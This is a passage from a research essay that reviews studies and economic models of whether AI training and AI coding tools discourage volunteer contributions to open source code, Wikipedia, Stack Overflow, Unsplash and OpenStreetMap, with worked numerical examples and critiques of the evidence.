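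Other comparisons seem to favour permissive licences. In *Open source software*, Fershtman and Gandal (2007) studied 71 SourceForge projects selected in January 2000 and found much higher output per contributor under less restrictive licences. They suggested that people who join restrictively licensed projects want to appear on the public list of contributors and have little reason to do more once they are on it. But their earlier working paper, *The Determinants of Output Per Contributor in Open Source Projects*, attributed much of the gap to restrictive projects having many more contributors.

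A project can have higher output per contributor and still produce less code in total. Suppose a GPL project has 40 contributors who write 20,000 lines between them, and a permissively licensed one has five who write 10,000. The permissive project's contributors write four times as much each, but the GPL project adds twice as much code to the commons. Von Krogh and colleagues cite the 2007 study as evidence that less restrictive licences attract more development activity, but the study's measure, output per person, cannot establish that.

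In a study of 138 projects, *Impacts of License Choice and Organizational Sponsorship on User Interest*, Stewart and colleagues (2006) found that the link between licence and development activity varied with the kind of sponsor. Users were most interested in permissively licensed software with a non-commercial sponsor, such as a university. Their explanation, which von Krogh and colleagues quote, is that a non-commercial sponsor can ease developers' worries about a project's future much as a restrictive licence can. If so, losing copyleft's protection should do the most harm in projects where volunteers have no trusted institution behind them.

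None of these studies shows how the same people behave under different licences. *The Scope of Open Source Licensing* (Lerner and Tirole, 2002) examined nearly 40,000 SourceForge projects. Projects for ordinary users tended to have restrictive licences, while those for programmers were less likely to. Comparing GPL projects with MIT projects therefore partly means comparing games with code libraries, which attract different people for different reasons. Project leaders also pick licences with particular contributors in mind, and a firm that hopes to sell a closed version will avoid the GPL from the start.

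A better test would follow the same contributors before and after a change in terms. Something like this happened when the photo site Unsplash released its members' pictures for AI research. Among licence studies, the closest equivalent would be a project that relicensed for reasons unrelated to its contributors, but this is rare. Asahi Linux changed its licence in response to copying, so either the copying or the new licence could explain any later change in contributions.

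The studies also describe a period when copyleft was more dominant. In GitHub's 2015 figures, the MIT licence covered about 45 per cent of licensed projects, and the GPL, LGPL and AGPL together covered about 24 per cent. Those figures are more than a decade old, and they give a small experiment the same weight as the Linux kernel, so they do not measure copyleft's share of the code that people use. But if permissive licences still lead, most developers who chose a licence had already agreed to let companies build closed products from their work. AI training could still offend them by omitting their names, but their licences never required companies to share what they built. The argument about copyleft would then apply to only a minority of licensed software projects, though it applies more widely to the share-alike text of Wikipedia and Stack Overflow.

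### What developers say about training itself

The most systematic attempt to ask developers about training came from BigCode, an open research project led by ServiceNow, a software company, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. BigCode gathered The Stack, 6.4 terabytes of permissively licensed code from GitHub, and trained a code-writing model called StarCoder on it. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) reports that project members consulted 50 people through interviews and workshops between January and March 2023. Most felt neutral or positive about companies and researchers training on their permissively licensed code. They liked having a tool that showed whether their code was in the collection, and nobody said they wanted to withdraw it.

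This evidence comes from a friendly audience and concerns a favourable case. Many of the 50 were research scientists, community managers or engineers with links to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, or to workshops on data rights. BigCode had left out copyleft code, so copyleft developers, whose licence terms AI companies are accused of breaking, had nothing to object to. It also published its training data and offered a search tool for tracing generated code to its source. People who were content with BigCode's approach might not accept a closed commercial model.

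Anyone could ask BigCode to remove their code, and 44 people had done so by the time it prepared the data for StarCoder. Some said BigCode should have asked permission first, and some thought it unfair to use their work without payment. Others worried about legal liability if a model's output led back to them, or about personal details in their code. A few thought their code too poor to learn from. Hughes and colleagues do not say how many gave each reason.

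Forty-four is a very small number for a collection of that size, but it is a poor measure of consent because developers had to hear about the tool before they could use it. Opting out also removed only a developer's own repositories and could leave copies made by other people, so even developers who strongly objected might have seen little point in it.

For *What Makes Code Generation Ethically Sourced?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people, including 21 researchers and five software developers. Six of the 32 had asked for their code to be removed from The Stack, and three of those six wanted companies to use code only with permission given in advance. When asked to define ethical sourcing in their own words, 15 of the 32 mentioned licensing or copyright, six mentioned consent and three mentioned paying people whose work is used as training data.

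Xu and colleagues also asked about the consequences of unethical sourcing, and three respondents foresaw harm to open source communities. One predicted that projects would close their code to keep it from scrapers, and another that "Less people will contribute to the commons". They were predicting what other developers would do, not reporting that they had cut back themselves. Two respondents said they didn't care about a model's sources as long as its code worked.

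Surveys of maintainers have focused more on AI tools than on training. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) reports a survey of ten maintainers of quantum computing software. Six used AI tools, and five had rules for AI contributions. Nine left written comments, most often about human oversight and the burden of reviewing changes. These comments fit the rival explanation of a flood of weak submissions, though nine people in one specialised field cannot settle the question.

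Some maintainers object to AI training. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) includes a rule from Shoelace, a library of parts for web pages, whose maintainer asks contributors not to submit AI-generated code on the grounds that the ethics of training on other people's code, and the status of its licences, "remain very questionable". Shoelace uses the permissive MIT licence, so a maintainer can allow closed reuse and still object to AI training. The maintainer restricted what others could submit but kept publishing. This is a minority position, as 83.3 per cent of the project policies in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) permit or encourage AI-assisted code.

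The largest expression of opposition comes from the members of Codeberg, who voted on two motions in July 2026. One declared that Codeberg does not and will not use its users' code or data to train AI. The other changed the terms of use to prohibit "vibe-coded" projects, which are made largely by AI. Greshake Tzovaras and colleagues report that the second motion passed by 358 votes to 144, with 14 abstentions and a turnout of about half the active members. They describe the first motion as less controversial.

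The vote on vibe-coded projects was mostly about what people may host on Codeberg, and someone could support the change without any view on copyleft or training. Codeberg's members are also unusual because they chose to join an association that runs an alternative to the commercial hosts, while developers who are happy with AI tools have less reason to leave GitHub. Even so, more than a quarter of voters opposed the change. Voting also takes far less effort than maintaining a project, and the members voted to keep their shared host going on terms they preferred.

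Greshake Tzovaras and colleagues describe another way that collecting training data can make a commons worse to use, even if its contributors don't object to training. AI companies' crawlers request every page on Codeberg, including each old version of files that have not changed. The requests slow the site for everyone and take up its administrators' time, and the limits that administrators impose in response also hinder ordinary users.

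Strong feelings about free software may also be a poor guide to what people will do. Omidmand and Nosratabadi found that the desire to help others correlated at 0.53 with people's stated intention to keep contributing, but at only 0.21 with the work they did. Enjoyment, community and altruism together correlated at 0.49 with intention and 0.21 with effort, while reputation, career and pay correlated at 0.32 with intention and 0.28 with effort. Omidmand and Nosratabadi suggest that volunteers often lack the time to act on their plans, whereas employers set aside hours for the work. The difference between the two groups of motives loses statistical significance without one unusually high result from a dissertation.

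Their finding is about plans to continue, and threats to quit may be no better at predicting what people do. A developer who says that AI companies have exploited free software may write as much of it next year as this year, while another who has never mentioned AI may gradually stop contributing after changing jobs. Dated records of commits, edits and answers can show both outcomes, but they cannot by themselves show why.

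## Experiments on contribution when terms, audience or rivals change

Dated records can explain why contributors leave, but only if something changed for some of them and not for others. Governments and companies sometimes cause such a change by accident, and economists treat the result as a natural experiment. Nobody seems to have found one in which AI training changed the terms for only some of the people who write copyleft code. But researchers have studied photographers whose pictures went into an AI dataset, volunteers who lost their readers, and a volunteer project whose users gained a free commercial alternative.

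### Unsplash's photos for AI

Unsplash is a website where photographers share pictures under a licence that lets anyone use them for free, even commercially, without crediting the photographer. In the summer of 2020 it released a dataset of 25,000 photos that companies could use to develop commercial AI systems. Peukert, Abeillon, Haese and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, compared photographers whose work was in the dataset with those whose work was not. Nobody has come closer to measuring the effect of training separately from competition with AI images, because image generators good enough to replace a photographer did not reach the public until 2022.

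Unsplash chose the photos with a database query for nature pictures already on the site. Photographers did not apply for inclusion, so unlike the developers who withdrew from BigCode's code collection, they did not sort themselves into the two groups by their opinion of AI. The dataset names the photographer of each picture, which let people check whether it contained their work. The query did not pick photographers at random, though, because someone who had uploaded hundreds of photos had many more chances of being selected than someone who had uploaded five.

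Unsplash also offered a far larger collection for non-commercial use, which probably included many of the other photographers' pictures. The study therefore measures a reaction to commercial AI use more than to AI use in general.

Peukert and colleagues followed 8,298 photographers with work in the dataset and 3,754 without. They used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed:

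effect = (change in uploads among photographers in the dataset) − (change in uploads among photographers outside it)

If the whole site became less popular, uploads would fall in both groups, and subtracting one group's change from the other's would remove the shared decline. The method gives the right answer only if both groups would have changed by the same number of uploads without the release.

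After the release, photographers in the dataset uploaded about 1.1 fewer photos a month than the comparison implied they otherwise would have, a fall of nearly 40 per cent relative to the average of 2.9. They were also more likely to leave the site. According to Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, an account from a co-author's university, the reaction was stronger among professionals and people with more photos in the dataset, and it grew after the image generator Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022. The comparison group faced that new competitor too, so a wider gap would fit the idea that photographers in the dataset had begun to take AI training more seriously.

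Many of the photographers also posted on Instagram, and their activity there did not change significantly, so they had apparently neither given up photography nor moved their pictures there. But photographers in the dataset were three times as likely as the others to join Unsplash+, a paid service whose terms rule out AI training. A photo that moves from the free site to the paid one is a loss to the commons, even though the photographer is still working.

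In a version revised in May 2025, Peukert and colleagues estimated the effect on the whole site. Photographers in the dataset made up about 5 per cent of contributors, so a 40 per cent fall among them is a 2 per cent fall overall (0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02). This calculation treats every contributor as equally active, but before the release photographers in the dataset uploaded 3.44 photos a month, 2.6 times the comparison group's 1.33. If all other contributors resembled the comparison group, the photographers in the dataset supplied about 12 per cent of new photos, and losing 1.1 of their 3.44 monthly photos would have cut the site's total by about 4 per cent.

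The loss, whether 2 or 4 per cent, is small mainly because the dataset was small. Companies train on nearly all of GitHub's public code and all of Wikipedia, so the loss there would be far greater if contributors reacted as strongly as these photographers apparently did.

### Ordinary fading as an explanation

The difference in earlier activity also casts doubt on the 40 per cent figure. People often lose interest in a site over time. If everyone's uploads fell by the same percentage, the more active group would lose more photos, and difference-in-differences would count the extra loss as an effect of the release. A general fall of 52 per cent would be enough to produce the entire result:

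| Uploads per month | Photographers in the dataset | Comparison photographers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 3.44 | 1.33 |
| After, if everyone uploads 52% less | 1.65 | 0.64 |
| Change | −1.79 | −0.69 |

The two changes differ by 1.1 photos a month, the same as the measured effect, even though the release had no effect in this example. The comparison group uploaded only 1.33 photos a month, so its uploads could not have fallen by more than that.

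Peukert and colleagues ran a Poisson regression, which works on a logarithmic scale and so compares percentage changes in uploads instead of changes in the number of photos. Across all users, the estimate was +0.06, meaning that photographers in the dataset uploaded about 6 per cent more than they would have if their uploads had changed by the same percentage as the comparison group's. That estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The large negative effect therefore appears when the researchers count photos but not when they compare percentages.

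Esade reports that the two groups behaved similarly before the release, but this doesn't distinguish between the two measures. If uploads were steady in both groups until 2020, both measures would have shown parallel trends until then and would differ only once uploads began to fall.

Several of the other findings have the same weakness. Professionals and people with many photos in the dataset probably already uploaded more, so an ordinary decline in activity would also reduce their uploads by more photos. The group that joined Unsplash+ at three times the comparison group's rate had also uploaded 2.6 times as much, which makes the difference less striking. The Instagram result rules out a general loss of interest in photography, but not a loss of interest in Unsplash.

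The higher rate of leaving is better evidence of a real reaction, because a site's most active users are normally less likely to quit than its occasional ones. The release probably drove some photographers away, but the number of photos the site lost as a result is much less certain, as is any estimate for the platform as a whole. Nobody asked the photographers why they left or uploaded less.

Esade also reports that over three years the release made new images about 4 per cent less varied and 2.5 per cent more repetitive. This matters because future models need varied material, but both estimates rely on a comparison between the same two groups.

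### From photographs to copyleft code

Even a reliable figure for Unsplash would be a poor guide to copyleft code. Unsplash's photographers had already allowed almost any use of their pictures, so AI training broke no promise to share adaptations. The GPL does contain such a promise, and developers who care about it might react more strongly than the photographers did.

Other differences suggest that developers would react less strongly than Unsplash photographers. An Unsplash photographer could find their own name in a list of 25,000 photos, while a developer's program is usually one among millions in a training set that the company keeps secret. Many photographers hope to sell pictures, and AI systems trained on photos may one day compete with them. Most open source developers in Lakhani and Wolf's survey said they needed the software they were writing, and they would still need it whatever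 an AI company did with the code.

It also matters who supplied the work to AI companies. Unsplash released the dataset itself, so photographers who left were leaving the party responsible. Developers who resent Copilot can similarly leave GitHub, but if they move their projects to Codeberg and keep working on them, the commons loses nothing. Wikipedia's editors have no such party to leave, so an editor who stops writing in protest against AI companies mainly hurts readers.

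Peukert and colleagues also discuss studies of DeviantArt, an online art community, and Lofter, a Chinese blogging site popular with fan artists. Both sites angered artists by introducing image generators. When DeviantArt launched its generator in November 2022, it allowed AI training on artists' work unless they opted out, but it reversed this policy after protests. Lofter's users objected in 2023 because they suspected the company of training on their drawings. These cases are more like what contributors face now than the Unsplash case is, but they are harder to interpret because, as with the release of ChatGPT, the grievance about training and the competition from AI began at the same time.

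### The missing experiment on code

No published experiment appears to have tested whether telling code contributors that companies train AI on their work changes what they do. The nearest one, *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026), asked Swiss residents whether they would donate their political chatbot conversations to open-source AI. Neither telling participants more about how the data would be used nor giving them more control over it made a detectable difference.

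That result is weak evidence that terms don't matter, because nearly everyone agreed to donate under every set of terms, which left little room for better terms to increase donations. Many participants wrote that they wanted to support research, improve AI or help democracy, and a commercial company might not have received the same goodwill. When they had the chance, participants also limited how others could use the data, as copyleft authors do.

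An experiment on code would be feasible. Researchers could pick several thousand developers from BigCode's collection, tell a random half that their code is there, and track both groups' public contributions for a year. If they extended the collection to copyleft code, they could test whether GPL authors react more than MIT authors, as the argument about copyleft implies. Because most developers already know that companies train on public code, the experiment would measure only the added effect of a personal notice, not the full effect of training.

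### Losing readers and fellow editors

AI can also discourage contributors by reducing their audience. In October 2005 the Chinese government blocked Chinese Wikipedia in mainland China. Editors in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and elsewhere could still contribute on the same terms. Zhang and Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, found that these editors reduced their contributions by 42.8 per cent on average.

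The usual economic theory of public goods predicts the opposite. Anyone can read others' articles, so each person has a reason to leave the writing to someone else, and that reason is stronger in a larger group. When the group shrinks, those who remain should write more. Zhang and Zhu explain the fall by the social benefits of contributing, which grow with the number of people taking part. An editor gets more from writing an article when more people will read it, improve it or argue about it. The editors who valued these benefits most also reduced their work most, which supports this explanation.

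A reaction of this size makes the original loss much worse. Suppose 100 editors contribute equally and a block cuts off 40 of them. The site would keep 60 per cent of its output if the other 60 carried on as before, but only 34 per cent if they cut back by 42.8 per cent.

Losing readers to AI would probably reduce editing less than the block did. The block removed fellow editors as well as readers. Much editing consists of correcting and extending what others have written, so some of the remaining editors may have contributed less simply because they had less to do. AI answers draw away readers first and leave the other editors in place, at least for a time. The block was also sudden and public, whereas editors may hardly notice a gradual fall in page views.

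A randomised trial on Stack Overflow shows more clearly how responses from other people affect contribution. For *Good Question!* (2026), researchers gave 22,856 users zero, one or two anonymous upvotes on a question they had recently posted. The upvotes led users to ask and answer more questions. The effect on asking faded within twelve weeks, but the effect on answering lasted.

The upvotes probably worked partly through the help they attracted. An upvote raises a question in the site's rankings, so more people see it and it is more likely to be answered. The researchers suggest that getting help from another person changes behaviour for longer than the upvote alone. If so, people who take their questions to a chatbot miss an experience that would have led some of them to answer other people's questions later, and chatbot use would reduce answers as well as questions. However, the trial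 measured the effect of adding encouragement, and removing it, as AI does, may not have an equal and opposite effect. The trial also tested people who had asked a question, while much of the site's knowledge comes from experienced users who mainly answer.

AI can also bring a commons more participants. Google's AI Overviews appear above the ordinary search results, summarising sources and linking to them, and those sources often include the discussion site Reddit. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) compares Reddit's ordinary communities, whose posts appear in the summaries, with its adult-only ones. Daily comments in the ordinary communities rose by 12.6 relative to the adult ones, a 12 per cent increase on an average of 105.4. The number of people commenting rose by 12.4 per cent, so the extra comments came mostly from additional people, not from regulars writing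 more.

The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which supports the claim that the summaries caused the increase. But Google's regular results also began to show Reddit more prominently in 2023 and 2024, which could have helped ordinary communities more than adult ones. A newcomer who leaves one comment is also very different from an editor who maintains an article for years. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that every AI answer reduces its sources' audience. It applies best to tools that show links, and much less to a chatbot that answers from its weights without naming sources.

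### A free rival to a volunteer map

OpenStreetMap, founded in 2004, is a world map that anyone may use and edit. Its data is copyleft because it carries a share-alike condition. Google Maps is free to use but closed, and Google introduced it in different countries at different times. OpenStreetMap volunteers had no reason to think Google had built it from their work, so the arrival of Google Maps shows the effect of a free rival without any grievance about training.

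Google Maps reached different countries at different times. In *How Competition Affects Contributions to Open Source Platforms*, Nagaraj and Piezunka used the difference in timing to compare countries that already had Google Maps with countries that did not yet have it. Their article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes data on millions of contributions in 87 countries between 2004 and 2015.

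The average change combines an increase in contributions from people who had joined OpenStreetMap before Google arrived with a fall in contributions from new recruits. Nagaraj and Piezunka attribute the increase to established members' attachment to an open map, which competition from a commercial rival seems to have strengthened. They attribute the fall to lower awareness, because people who found what they needed on Google Maps were less likely to discover OpenStreetMap.

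Nagaraj and Piezunka also tested whether their method could have produced these effects by accident. They shuffled Google Maps' arrival dates among countries and reran the analysis. The effects disappeared, so the results depend on when Google Maps actually arrived in each country.

A project that attracts fewer new members can still receive more contributions for a while. Suppose a project has 100 members who each make ten contributions a year, and 20 members leave and 20 join every year. It receives 1,000 contributions a year. Then a rival arrives. Existing members contribute 10 per cent more, but only 14 people join each year. Contributions rise to 1,020 in the first year, then fall to about 956 in the second and 831 in the fifth, as the original members leave and too few people replace them. In the long run, contributions settle at 700 a year. In this invented example, a study covering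 only the first year after the rival arrived could conclude that competition had helped.

The study suggests that the substitution effect of AI should appear early as a fall in the number of first-time contributors, though it may not show in total contributions at first. Chatbots could reduce awareness of open projects even more than Google Maps did. Someone who looks up an address on Google Maps learns that online maps exist and might look for others, but someone who receives working code from a chatbot may never learn which project it resembles.

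The increase among established members may not carry over to AI. They may have worked harder because Google was an outside competitor they wanted to beat. If an AI company trained on their work, extra effort could instead feel like unpaid help for the competitor. Unlike a chatbot, Google also recruited its own volunteers, inviting people in many countries to draw its maps through a tool called Map Maker. Part of the fall in OpenStreetMap's recruits may therefore reflect people who chose to volunteer for Google.

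### Sharing as a bet on other people

In *Initiating Private-Collective Innovation*, Gächter, von Krogh and Haefliger (2010) studied people who fund an innovation themselves and must decide whether to give the knowledge away, as the founders of an open source project do. Established projects can rely on members who have seen one another share for years, but founders make this choice before a community exists. The researchers worked out what self-interested players would do, then had people play the game in a laboratory.

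In their analysis, sharing is a coordination game, meaning that the best choice depends on what the other person does. An invented example shows why this makes sharing fragile. Two programmers, Ana and Ben, each have half of a useful program. Ana's payoffs are:

| | Ben shares | Ben keeps his half |
|---|---|---|
| Ana shares | 10 | 2 |
| Ana keeps her half | 8 | 5 |

Ana does better by sharing if she expects Ben to share, and by keeping her half if she expects him to keep his. Ben faces the same payoffs, so there are two stable outcomes, one where both share and one where both keep, although both are better off if they share. Let *p* be Ana's estimate of the probability that Ben will share. Sharing is worth more to her when 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) is greater than 8*p* + 5(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above 0.6.

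Suppose anyone who shares loses one point because an outside company uses the code and gives nothing back. Ana's payoffs for sharing fall to 9 and 1, and she needs to be more than 80 per cent confident that Ben will share, up from 60 per cent. If the loss were greater than two points, she would do better to keep her half even if she were certain Ben would share.

Gächter and colleagues found the fragility they had predicted, but in some situations people shared much more than the theory implied. They concluded that both payoffs and social preferences, such as a concern for fairness or for the other person's welfare, influenced the players. These preferences could make real programmers less sensitive to a small loss than Ana is. They could also reduce sharing, if programmers see a company's use of their work as unfair and are willing to give up something to avoid helping it.

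The laboratory game had no outside company, so it cannot show how large the loss from AI training would be or whether people would feel it as a loss. It does suggest that projects would be most at risk when contributors are least sure that others will share. In the example, members of an established project who are 95 per cent sure that the others will keep sharing would carry on after losing a point. Two strangers who are only 70 per cent sure of each other would have started a project before the loss, but not after it.

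## Economic models of AI use and voluntary contribution

In the invented game with Ana and Ben, anyone who shared code lost a point when an outside company used it. Economists have modelled the substitution effect, and the loss of audience that comes with it, across whole markets. None of their models depends on anyone breaking a licence, so where they predict a decline, people would contribute less even if every AI company followed the terms of all the code it trained on.

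### Sharing as long as users reward it

In *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) modelled what happens to open source software when coding agents choose and assemble packages (programs or libraries that others can build on) for people who may never read the documentation. In their model, a developer first pays to build a program without knowing how good it will be. Most programs turn out mediocre and a few excellent. The developer then decides whether to share the program, which means paying a fixed cost to package, document and maintain it. Each user brings the developer some reward, such as reputation, a consulting job or a sale of a paid extra, and better programs attract more users. The developer shares the program if the total reward covers the cost of sharing.

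Koren and colleagues set the number of users to one for convenience. With that number written out, their result for shared packages is:

*N* = *U* × *r* / (*k* × *c*)

*N* is the number of shared packages, *U* the number of users, *r* the reward per user and *c* the cost of sharing. The constant *k* is the ratio of what the average shared package earns to what the least popular one earns. It equals 2 with the paper's preferred values.

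Suppose a million people each use one package, each user is worth $1 a year to the package's maintainer, and sharing a package costs $5,000 a year. The least popular shared package needs 5,000 users to cover its cost, and the average one has 10,000, so maintainers share 100 packages. If the reward falls to 50 cents, the least popular package needs 10,000 users and the average one has 20,000, so maintainers share only 50. The number of shared packages is therefore proportional to the reward per user. It doesn't depend on how many programs developers build. Building more programs gives developers more to share, but the programs compete for the same users, which raises the quality a program needs to be worth sharing, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

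AI enters when a user has picked a package and decides whether to use it directly or through an agent. The share of users who choose the agent is:

*v* = *z*^θ / (1 + *z*^θ)

Here *z* is the agent's productivity relative to direct use, and θ (theta) is how readily people switch to whichever is better. If the two are equally productive (*z* = 1), half of users choose the agent. With θ = 3.5, an agent that is 20 per cent more productive attracts about 65 per cent of users, since 1.2^3.5 is about 1.89 and 1.89/2.89 is about 0.65.

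Koren and colleagues then assume that people who work through an agent bring the maintainer nothing. The average reward per user falls to (1 − *v*) of its old level, and so do shared packages, which are proportional to the reward. The paper's long-run theorem gives the same result. The table applies the paper's formulas with θ = 3.5 and the preferred values for everything else.

| Agent's productivity (*z*) | Users choosing the agent | Shared packages left | Programs still built | Users' overall benefit |
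|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 31% | 69% | 65% | 85% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% | 45% | 74% |
| 1.2 | 65% | 35% | 30% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 81% | 19% | 15% | 50% |
| 2.0 | 92% | 8% | 6% | 34% |

*The last three columns are percentages of the level without AI.*

The number of programs developers build falls by an even larger proportion than the number they share, because they make new software partly out of old software, and a poorer stock of packages raises their costs. Users lose too. When *z* is 1.2, the agent makes any given package about 35 per cent more useful, but users' overall benefit falls by 37 per cent because they have so many fewer packages to choose from.

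That loss depends on the assumption that human developers remain essential to making software. The chardet rewrite suggests that an agent can sometimes write a replacement for a missing package on request. Users would then lose less than the table shows, but the maintainer's reward would still fall.

The outcome is very different if only developers have adopted AI, which Koren and colleagues call the short run. Users still read the documentation and reward maintainers, while agents make programs cheaper to build. With the same 65 per cent share applied to developers' work, they build 12 per cent more programs. The number they share doesn't change, because users' total reward supports no more packages than before, so more programs go unshared. The average quality of shared packages rises by about 4 per cent. The model predicts rising activity on code hosts before a decline, so a rise doesn't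 rule the decline out.

### What it would take to keep supply level

Koren and colleagues took their parameter values from other research. They assumed that existing software accounts for a third of what goes into new software, based on studies of how firms combine software and labour. They took the inequality between projects from the distribution of GitHub stars, which work like bookmarks. They had no direct estimate of how easily users swap one package for another, so they borrowed one from video games. They set θ to 3 or 4, while experiments with AI coding assistants implied a value of about 2.8.

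These choices affect users' losses and the number of programs built, but not the main result that the number of shared packages falls in step with the reward per user. The prediction depends on whether AI use cuts maintainers' rewards in proportion. Koren and colleagues cite Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for styling web pages whose creator reported lower revenue and fewer visits to its documentation while its use grew. Tailwind sells products to people who visit its documentation, which makes it a good example of the mechanism but an unusual open source project.

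They also calculated how much AI users would have to contribute to keep the number of programs from falling. If 70 per cent of people use agents and θ is 3, agents cut the cost of building software by about 12 per cent, so developers would build as many programs as before even if the average reward per user fell by 11 per cent. That reward would fall by 70 per cent if AI users contributed nothing. To limit the fall to 11 per cent, each AI user would have to be worth at least 84 per cent as much to maintainers as a direct user. If AI users contributed nothing, at least 84 per cent of maintainers' rewards would have to come from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants or company licences.

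These payments would keep the number of programs built level, but an 11 per cent lower reward would still mean 11 per cent fewer shared packages. Under the model's formula, keeping the number of shared packages level would require AI users to bring in as much as direct users do, unless sharing became cheaper.

Koren and colleagues suggest that AI companies share subscription revenue with maintainers according to which packages their agents use, much as Spotify pays musicians. Whitacre (2026), in *Fueling Open Source with Vibes & Money*, replied that musicians don't love Spotify. Whitacre, who is involved in two schemes that fund open source, had proposed a similar plan to add a charge for open source to cloud companies' invoices. Talks with possible participants showed how much effort the coordination would take.

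### What could keep people sharing

Whitacre's main objection is that "Open Source is not a business model at all" but a way for a community to develop software. On this view, AI threatens companies that earn money alongside a free project, such as the one behind Tailwind, but a community that gives its work away can outlive them. The surveys of developers support part of this view, since many said they needed the software themselves or enjoyed writing it.

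But enjoyment has to be strong to change the percentage decline the model predicts. Suppose a maintainer's pleasure in publishing a package is worth $2,000 a year. Users then need to supply only $3,000 of the $5,000 cost, so the same million users support about 167 packages instead of 100. If 65 per cent of them switch to agents, the number still falls to 35 per cent of its previous level, about 58. Maintainers whose pleasure or own need covers the whole cost will share their packages even with no users, so the size of the decline depends on how much of the commons comes from them. Pleasure is less likely to cover the cost of maintaining a popular package for strangers than the cost of writing it.

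Agents could also reduce the effort of sharing by writing documentation, preparing releases and sorting bug reports. Koren and colleagues keep this effort fixed. In their formula, a fall in the effort of sharing offsets an equal percentage fall in the reward, so if 65 per cent of users switched to agents, the effort would have to fall by 65 per cent to keep the number of shared packages level. Whitacre believes that agents let competent developers make contributions they would otherwise not have had time for. He cites OpenClaw as an example of AI's energy. Peter Steinberger built it with AI agents, and it became the 14th most popular project on GitHub within three months. This one success doesn't contradict the model, which predicts more building while users still give projects direct attention. Agents can also increase the effort of sharing by flooding maintainers with weak submissions,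 a problem that Whitacre expects to be temporary.

There is some evidence that AI helps people give back. Earlier research found that active Stack Overflow users who asked more questions tended to answer fewer, and took this as a sign of free riding. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) suggests that some of these users were willing to reciprocate but found answering too hard, and that AI made it easier. It also found that producing more answers does not necessarily mean producing answers the community values, and less experienced users may need other help with that.

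Koren and colleagues also assume a fixed number of users. Agents let people who can't program build software, so the number could grow. If it tripled while 65 per cent used agents, there would be slightly more direct users than before, and as many shared packages. But newcomers who can't program would mostly use agents, so the number of direct users would probably grow much less than the total.

### Forums that compete with AI

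Each user of a question-and-answer forum benefits other users as well as the people who answer. Taitler and Ben-Porat (2024) model this effect in *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* and show that adding an AI service can leave all users worse off. The title refers to the finding that adding a road to a network can make everyone's journey longer.

In their model, people choose in each round between an AI and a forum such as Stack Overflow. The AI becomes less useful the longer its owner goes without training it, because its knowledge gets out of date. The forum becomes more useful as more people use it. If *A* and *F* are the benefits of the AI and the forum in the previous round, the share of people who pick the AI is *e*^*A* / (*e*^*A* + *e*^*F*), so most people choose the better option but some don't.

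In their numerical example, the AI is worth 3 just after training and half as much after each further round. The forum is worth 1 if everyone uses it and 0 if nobody does. Everyone starts on the AI, and its owner trains it only once. Working through their formulas gives these results:

| Round | Share using the AI | Average benefit this round | Total so far | Total with only the forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
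| 1 | 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 95% | 1.43 | 4.43 | 2 |
| 3 | 81% | 0.64 | 5.07 | 3 |
| 4 | 64% | 0.37 | 5.45 | 4 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.34 | 5.79 | 5 |
| 6 | 42% | 0.37 | 6.16 | 6 |
| 7 | 38% | 0.40 | 6.56 | 7 |

From the third round on, people get less than the forum alone would have given them, and by the seventh they are worse off in total. The forum does not recover fully, because it is useful only if many people return at once. Ana and Ben face the same difficulty, since neither gains by moving first.

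The outcome depends on how often the AI's owner trains it. In this example the most profitable plan is to train in seven of 20 rounds, and users are better off than with the forum alone. Taitler and Ben-Porat proved that with other numbers the most profitable plan harms users. If people always choose the better option and an empty forum is worthless, even an outdated AI keeps all its users, so its owner has no reason to train it again. They propose that a regulator limit the time between trainings.

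The model has only one AI company. Competitors would give each company a reason to train more often, which would make this kind of harm less likely. But the model omits a danger that Taitler and Ben-Porat describe in their introduction. In their formulas, training restores the AI to full usefulness even if the forum is empty. If training needed fresh answers from the forum, frequent training would not be enough to protect users. The model also doesn't distinguish people who ask from people who answer, so it can't show how the few experienced users who write most of the good answers would respond.

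Taitler and Ben-Porat treated the forum as passive, although they noted that Stack Overflow had agreed to a partnership with OpenAI while they were writing. In *From Competition to Collaboration*, Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026) gave the forum an active role. They proposed that an AI company send a forum questions that its model can't answer well. The forum chooses which ones to publish, people answer them, and the company learns from the answers while the forum regains some of its activity.

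Fono and colleagues argue that if a forum took payment, volunteers might feel that others were selling their unpaid work, and the forum might start to serve its sponsor. This conflicts with Koren and colleagues' call for AI companies to pay maintainers. Both could be right about different people, since a maintainer who already earns consulting fees from a project loses income when users disappear, while someone who answers questions for points and thanks has no income to replace.

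Fono and colleagues tested the scheme in simulations using three small language models and real questions from Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. They measured a question's value to the company by how badly the model predicted its words, and its value to the forum by how many views it had received. These values often differed, since a question that a model predicts badly may interest few people. Even so, without either side disclosing private information, the company obtained 51 to 63 per cent of the value the researchers estimated it could get if both disclosed everything, and the forum obtained 58 to 70 per cent of its equivalent.

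No volunteers answered questions in these simulations. The scheme works only if people will answer, for free, questions they know come from an AI company trying to improve its model. People who enjoy hard questions might do so, but those who already resent AI training might refuse, or leave the forum because it accepted the questions. In that case, the attempt to repair the substitution effect would create a training effect. The measure of value could also lead the company to mistake a merely confusing question for a valuable one, because a model may predict the words of either badly.

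### Knowledge as a by-product of effort

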